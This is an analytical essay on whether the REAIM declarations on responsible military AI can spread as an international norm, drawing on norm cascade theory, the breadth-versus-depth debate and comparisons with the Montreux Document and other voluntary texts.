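The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the best-known account of how international norms spread in 1998. It has three stages. First, a few committed people or governments ("norm entrepreneurs") try to persuade states to adopt a new standard. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, whose campaign for wounded soldiers led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If the entrepreneurs persuade enough states to reach a tipping point, a "norm cascade" begins, in which governments adopt the standard largely because others have, and they want to belong and look legitimate. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as has happened in most countries with women's right to vote.

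Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. By 1930, after more than 80 years of campaigning, 20 countries had given women the vote, about a third of the states that then existed. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. About 60 governments supported the campaign to ban anti-personnel mines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

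The figure of a third comes from past cases, and the two authors had no theory to explain it. They also thought it matters which states join. Some are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the ban, whereas Britain and France, which produced them, probably were. But a cascade does not need every important state, since the norm against mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

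A norm on military AI would need the support of at least a third of the 193 UN members, or 65 states. The Call to Action has 57 endorsers (equal to about 30% of the UN membership), the Blueprint has 61 (about 32%) and the Pathways has 45 (about 23%). The Blueprint came within four states of the threshold, while the Pathways is 20 short. The Call did best among critical states because both the United States and China endorsed it. Of those two, only the United States endorsed the Blueprint, and neither has endorsed the Pathways. Russia, India and Israel have endorsed none of the three. Just Security wrote before the A Coruña summit that the American change of position had made a global norm cascade even harder, partly because so much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States.

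Whether support has passed the rough tipping point depends on the norm. At least 70 governments, all but one of them UN members, have endorsed at least one REAIM document. That is about 36% of the UN membership, enough to pass the tipping point for the few ideas that all three texts share, chiefly that international law applies to military AI and that people remain responsible for how they use it. Support for the more practical ideas is well short of that point. For example, only the 45 endorsers of the Pathways have supported keeping audit trails throughout a system's life.

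The theory also applies imperfectly to voluntary texts. Finnemore and Sikkink worked mostly from cases in which adopting a norm changed something, often through a treaty. They suggest that the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force can serve as a rough measure of critical mass. Countries that joined the mine ban had to destroy their stockpiles, but endorsing a REAIM text doesn't require a government to do anything, so 61 endorsements are much weaker evidence of commitment than 61 ratifications.

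Military use of AI is also harder to observe than the use of landmines. Journalists can photograph a minefield, but they can rarely find out how much time an officer had to check a list of targets. In the second stage, governments and campaigners praise states that follow the norm and embarrass those that break it, which they can't do without knowing how an army uses its software.

One part of the theory fits REAIM better. Finnemore and Sikkink argued that professional training can turn a norm into a habit, and that people who repeatedly work together on technical tasks may come to share standards without intending to. According to Just Security, sharing knowledge and practices could likewise help clarify norms and make them habitual. Weapons lawyers and test engineers who meet at the summits could take methods home, even to countries that endorsed none of the declarations, and a count of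 endorsements would not measure this kind of influence.

### Breadth against depth

Diplomats often assume that a text can have many supporters or strong content, but not both. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define an agreement as deep if states have to behave very differently because of it, and shallow if they can carry on much as they would have anyway. Suppose governments agreed to give an officer at least five minutes to check the list of forty buildings. The agreement would have no depth for an army that already allows ten minutes, since it would change nothing, but an army that allows two would have to slow down its strikes.

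The three authors were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements, even with little enforcement. They compared these scholars to a school board member who hears that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. Those orchestras may have chosen easier pieces, just as states may keep their agreements because they choose easy ones.

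They illustrated the point with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one side cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even the threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of only about 37%. Deep agreements therefore need strong enforcement, and one way to make them work is to admit only states that are unlikely to cheat. That would explain why deep agreements tend to have few members. Downs and colleagues wrote that they "do not know" whether states really have to choose between breadth and depth.

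Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit by simple majority. The sixth state gets the limit it wants. If only the five most willing states are members, the third gets the limit it wants, which is stricter. But many agreements let members adopt different policies. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did not require all countries to reach the same level of emissions. When each member has its own target, admitting a reluctant state does not loosen anyone else's.

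As membership grows, it could still become harder to agree on deeper commitments. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, raises this possibility for organisations that decide by consensus, where each new member can also object.

The three REAIM declarations are too few to establish whether firmer or more detailed text reduces support. The text became firmer between The Hague and Seoul, yet the number of endorsers rose by four. Support then fell by about a quarter between Seoul and A Coruña, when the text became more detailed. Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, but American policy also changed in that period.

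Detail is also different from depth. The Pathways requires nothing, so it has almost no depth for a government that ignores it. For a government that intends to follow it, the depth depends on what its army already has in place. Britain and Senegal both endorsed it, but Britain already had a national policy, while Senegal may have to build much of what the text recommends. REAIM therefore shows, at most, a tension between breadth and specificity.

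The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems is a clearer example. Its language is firm, and 118 states voted for it, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so the demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems required no change from them. The nine nuclear-armed states, which would have had to change their practices or at least explain them, all voted against the resolution or abstained.

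REAIM's drafters give every endorser the same recommendations and soften them with phrases such as "as applicable" so that reluctant governments can accept them. Gilligan's argument also suggests an option they have not tried, in which each government attaches its own short list of promises. The Netherlands might commit to audit trails for targeting software by a certain date, and a small country that buys its drones abroad might commit to asking for test results in its next contract. A cautious government could then join with a modest list without weakening anyone else's.

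### How other voluntary texts have fared

Governments have written several other non-binding texts on how armed forces should behave. The table compares four of them with the Pathways.

| Text | Main content | Endorsing states over time |
|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document, 2008 | Existing law and good practice on private military companies | 17 at launch; nearly 60 later |
| Explosive weapons declaration, 2022 | Protection of civilians from bombing and shelling in towns | 83 on 18 November 2022 |
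| Political Declaration, 2023 | Ten measures for responsible military AI | 47 in November 2023; 54 in March 2024 |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Human control of AI-enabled weapons | Fewer than 30 at launch |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 21 recommendations on military AI | 35 on 5 February 2026; 45 in July 2026 |

The US-led Political Declaration is the closest comparison. The version of February 2023 had 12 guidelines, one of them on human control of nuclear decisions. By that November, when other governments began to endorse it, American drafters had reduced the text to ten measures and removed the nuclear guideline, more than two years before REAIM's drafters dropped the subject. Under the first measure, states should ensure that their armed forces "adopt and implement" the principles. The Lieber Institute commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence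 and Autonomy* takes this to mean that endorsement involves work inside defence organisations as well as political support.

Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023. By January 2024 there were 51. Senior American officials had given briefings during the autumn, according to Javadi and Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the total at 54 in March. That month, 161 participants from 60 countries met to plan three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were to chair with the United States.

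The Political Declaration counts against a simple trade-off between breadth and specificity, since it was more specific than the Call and had nearly as many endorsers, though China was not among them. It also had working groups, which RSIS later recommended for REAIM. But the process stopped after the American administration changed in 2025. The text and its list of endorsers remain, but the United States no longer brings the endorsers together, and none of the other four chairs seems to have taken over. REAIM's arrangement is sturdier because the Netherlands and South Korea share the work with a changing host, and its third summit went ahead without American leadership.

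The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons shows that a text on the conduct of war can attract far more support. Endorsing governments agreed to have their armed forces adopt policies to avoid harming civilians, including by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas. *List of endorsing states, as of 18 November 2022* (2022), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, has 83 names, including the United States, Britain and France. Of those, 81 are UN members, or 42% of the UN's membership, well above the supposed tipping point.

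Yet armies have continued to bomb and shell cities, notably in Ukraine and Gaza. Russia and Israel have not endorsed the declaration, and neither have China and India. The declaration may have changed planning or training in some endorsing countries, but endorsement by more than a third of the world's states, including three permanent members of the Security Council, did not produce an obvious norm cascade.

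The explosive weapons declaration may help explain why some EU members endorsed the Call but not the Pathways. Of the five that did so, four (Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) were also the only EU members that did not endorse the explosive weapons declaration. The United States endorsed that declaration, so the four can't have stayed out of it to follow Washington. They may have been reluctant, well before the tensions of 2026, to accept even voluntary limits on how they could fight Russia. They endorsed the Call three months after the declaration, but the Call contained no comparable limit on how they could use their weapons.

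The 2025 Paris declaration is the narrowest of the texts on AI. France launched it during the week of the AI Action Summit, separately from the summit's main declaration on civilian AI. It concerns human control of weapons that use AI, the subject on which REAIM's drafters have been most cautious. It started with under 30 governments, fewer than endorsed the Pathways on its first day. That would fit a trade-off between a narrow focus and wide support, though the organisers also had no worldwide consultations to build on.

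The Montreux Document is the most encouraging precedent. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began work on it after private security contractors became common in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its first part restates the law that already applies, and its second lists good practices for governments that hire, host or license these contractors. Only 17 states supported it in September 2008, but they included the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan. The number has since grown to nearly 60, and supporters have met in a regular forum since 2014.

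Supporters of the Montreux Document kept the same text, so endorsements accumulated. REAIM's organisers have produced a new text at each summit, restarting the count each time. Officials who spent months getting approval for the Blueprint had to start again for the Pathways. If the organisers kept the existing documents open for endorsement instead of writing new ones, as RSIS's proposal for a summit without an outcome document would allow, they could spend the next few years recruiting endorsers and helping them carry out what they had endorsed.

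### Whether governments have changed what they do

The best-supported effect of these declarations is on what diplomats discuss. UNIDIR (2025) credits REAIM and similar initiatives with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons and building momentum for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. SIPRI also dates the growing attention to military AI as a separate subject to 2023, the year of the first summit. UNIDIR has advised successive REAIM hosts, so it is not neutral, but the resolution's sponsorship and wording support its claim. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution within weeks of the Seoul summit, and it repeats phrases from the Blueprint.

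The evidence on conduct is weaker. Afina found that governments in every region reported "tangible progress" between the 2024 and 2025 consultations. Some had written or revised national AI strategies or policies for their armed forces. Others described good practices in procurement, legal review and coordination between ministries. Afina sees this as a sign of the "catalytic effect" of regular regional dialogue. Officials also discussed the practical details with more understanding than a year earlier, she observed.

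The connection is plausible, because an official who has to describe national policy at a regional meeting has a reason to make sure a policy exists. But governments were reporting on themselves, UNIDIR was assessing consultations it had run, and South Korea and Spain paid for the study. Governments that had declined to endorse the Blueprint also took part, so even if the consultations did prompt new policies, that is evidence for the value of the meetings more than of endorsement.

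Other pressures would have led defence ministries to write policies anyway. AI was spreading quickly through their armies, and they could see what it could do in the war in Ukraine. The United States, Britain, France and NATO had policies in place before the first REAIM summit, so REAIM could not have prompted those. India, which has endorsed none of the three texts, launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024, a month after attending the Seoul summit. REAIM may have influenced that decision, or the plan may already have been well advanced.

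Kenya is one of the few countries to have tied its intentions to a REAIM document. According to ADF Magazine, defence minister Soipan Tuya called Kenya "steadfast in her commitment" to implementing the Blueprint. In June 2024 the chief of the defence forces, Charles Kahariri, had said that a comprehensive framework for military AI was essential. These are statements of intent. There would be evidence of an effect if Kenya published a policy that used the Blueprint's provisions, or if its armed forces began to review AI systems they had previously bought without a review.

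Legal reviews are also hard to study because governments seldom publish them. A responsible-AI officer would be easier to spot, but the governments recommended that post only in February 2026, and no government seems to have announced an appointment in response. Ministries can take a long time to create a senior post, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of whether the recommendation has had any effect. A better test would compare endorsing states with similar states that did not endorse, and check when each wrote its policy and whether officials drew on a REAIM text. No such study seems to have been published.

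The clearest change in an endorser's policy has been away from the norm. The United States endorsed both the Call and the Blueprint, but according to Just Security, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The strategy limits constraints on military AI to those needed for "any lawful use". It doesn't show how individual units test or use their systems, and many older procedures may have survived. But the United States, which had done most to promote the norm, did not have to withdraw an endorsement or justify itself to the other endorsers. The norm therefore appears to be still in the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model.

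### What companies, researchers and campaigners have contributed

In REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the endorsing governments say the forum's "distinct added value" lies in its multistakeholder character. They want experts in technology, industry, law, ethics and military operations to generate practical ideas, then test and refine them. The summits have provided the opportunity. The Hague summit alone had about 35 breakout sessions, 20 demonstrations of AI and separate programmes for academics and students, according to Javadi and Onderco.

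Researchers have had the most visible influence on the texts. The Global Commission's guiding principles reappear in the Pathways, and regional consultations run by outside organisations gave drafters much of their material. Researchers also use the summits to maintain contacts that governments have let weaken. In A Coruña, UNIDIR met experts from CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, to discuss the dialogue on AI and security that CISS runs with the Brookings Institution in Washington. These unofficial talks can't commit either government, but they let Chinese and American specialists compare ideas on confidence-building while neither government endorses the summit's text.

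Afina reports that participants in all regions now regard companies as decisive, because their engineers choose the data, design the screens, run many of the tests and maintain the systems after delivery.

So far companies have offered advice and shown their products, but have promised very little. Alongside the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a closed meeting with industry representatives about misuse, gaps in testing and priorities for governance. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. This rule probably made the discussion franker, but it also made it impossible for outsiders to hold anyone to what they said. UNIDIR also states that working with it on its voluntary framework for industry implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment.

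No company, university or campaign group appears on the hosts' published lists, although the Call and the Blueprint were both open to them and company participation is REAIM's main distinction. Some organisations may have expressed support without a public record.

Governments and companies went further with private security firms. Two years after the Montreux Document, companies began to sign an international code of conduct. An association of governments, companies and civil society groups has overseen the code since 2013, certifying members and handling complaints. The association has not ended abuses by contractors, and firms outside it can still find clients. But a government hiring a guard company can ask that it be a member, while there is no comparable list for governments buying targeting programs. UNIDIR's framework could develop into something similar if defence ministries wrote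 it into their contracts.

Campaigners have had less success with the texts. None of the three documents includes their central demands, a ban on some autonomous weapons and a clear standard of human control. Campaigners have used the summits more to criticise what governments wrote than to shape it. This criticism is useful because governments rarely point out the weaknesses of a text they have just negotiated.

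### Whether middle powers can do without the largest militaries

One argument for continuing REAIM without Washington and Beijing is that middle powers, meaning influential countries that are not great powers, have led it from the start, as Horowitz and Kahn point out. They suggest that these countries use the summits to help each other, and countries in the Global South, adopt AI safely. REAIM could also take over some of the training that the Political Declaration's members had begun. In their view, the organisers should always invite the United States and China but not worry too much about how far they take part. RSIS also thinks that Dutch and South Korean leadership can keep REAIM going, though it is concerned about the fall in endorsements.

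Horowitz and Kahn add that most armed forces are adopting AI with incomplete policies or none, and want to know how to use it safely and effectively. UN diplomats tend to focus on restrictions, but a forum for officers and engineers can work on safe and effective use now. If that work waited for American policy to settle, armies would have to learn from their own accidents.

However, Just Security warned that the process would lack strong engagement from any major military power unless China stepped up, which it thought unlikely. Through joint operations and equipment sales, the countries with the largest programmes will set many of the habits that others copy. Middle powers can't open a crisis line between Washington and Beijing, or reduce the risk that the two misread each other's automated systems. They also have commercial interests. South Korea wants to sell weapons, and the Dutch government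 promoted REAIM partly to protect its companies from unequal rules.

The case for the middle powers is strongest where a country benefits from good practice whatever its rivals do, as with legal review, operator training and procurement. Buyers also have some influence over suppliers in countries that did not endorse. Japan, Germany, Britain, Canada and Australia have all endorsed the Pathways and buy American military technology. If they asked for the same test results and audit records, an American company might find it cheaper to include these with every version of a product than to make a special version for each customer. The buyers would then influence American practice without an American endorsement. But their procurement offices would have to agree on common requirements and turn down products that did not meet them.

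The case is weakest for limits that work only if rivals also accept them, such as rules to prevent incidents between opposing forces or to keep people in control of nuclear warning systems. Middle powers can draft such rules and keep them ready. The United States and China supported the Montreux Document from the beginning, so it doesn't show how to do this without them.

Money may be the more immediate problem. The governments named no budget in the Pathways, a gap RSIS had already criticised in the Blueprint. Training weapons lawyers and testing staff for a few dozen armies would cost little compared with a single fighter programme. The 45 endorsers include several of the world's largest defence spenders and could pay for this training without any help from the United States or China.
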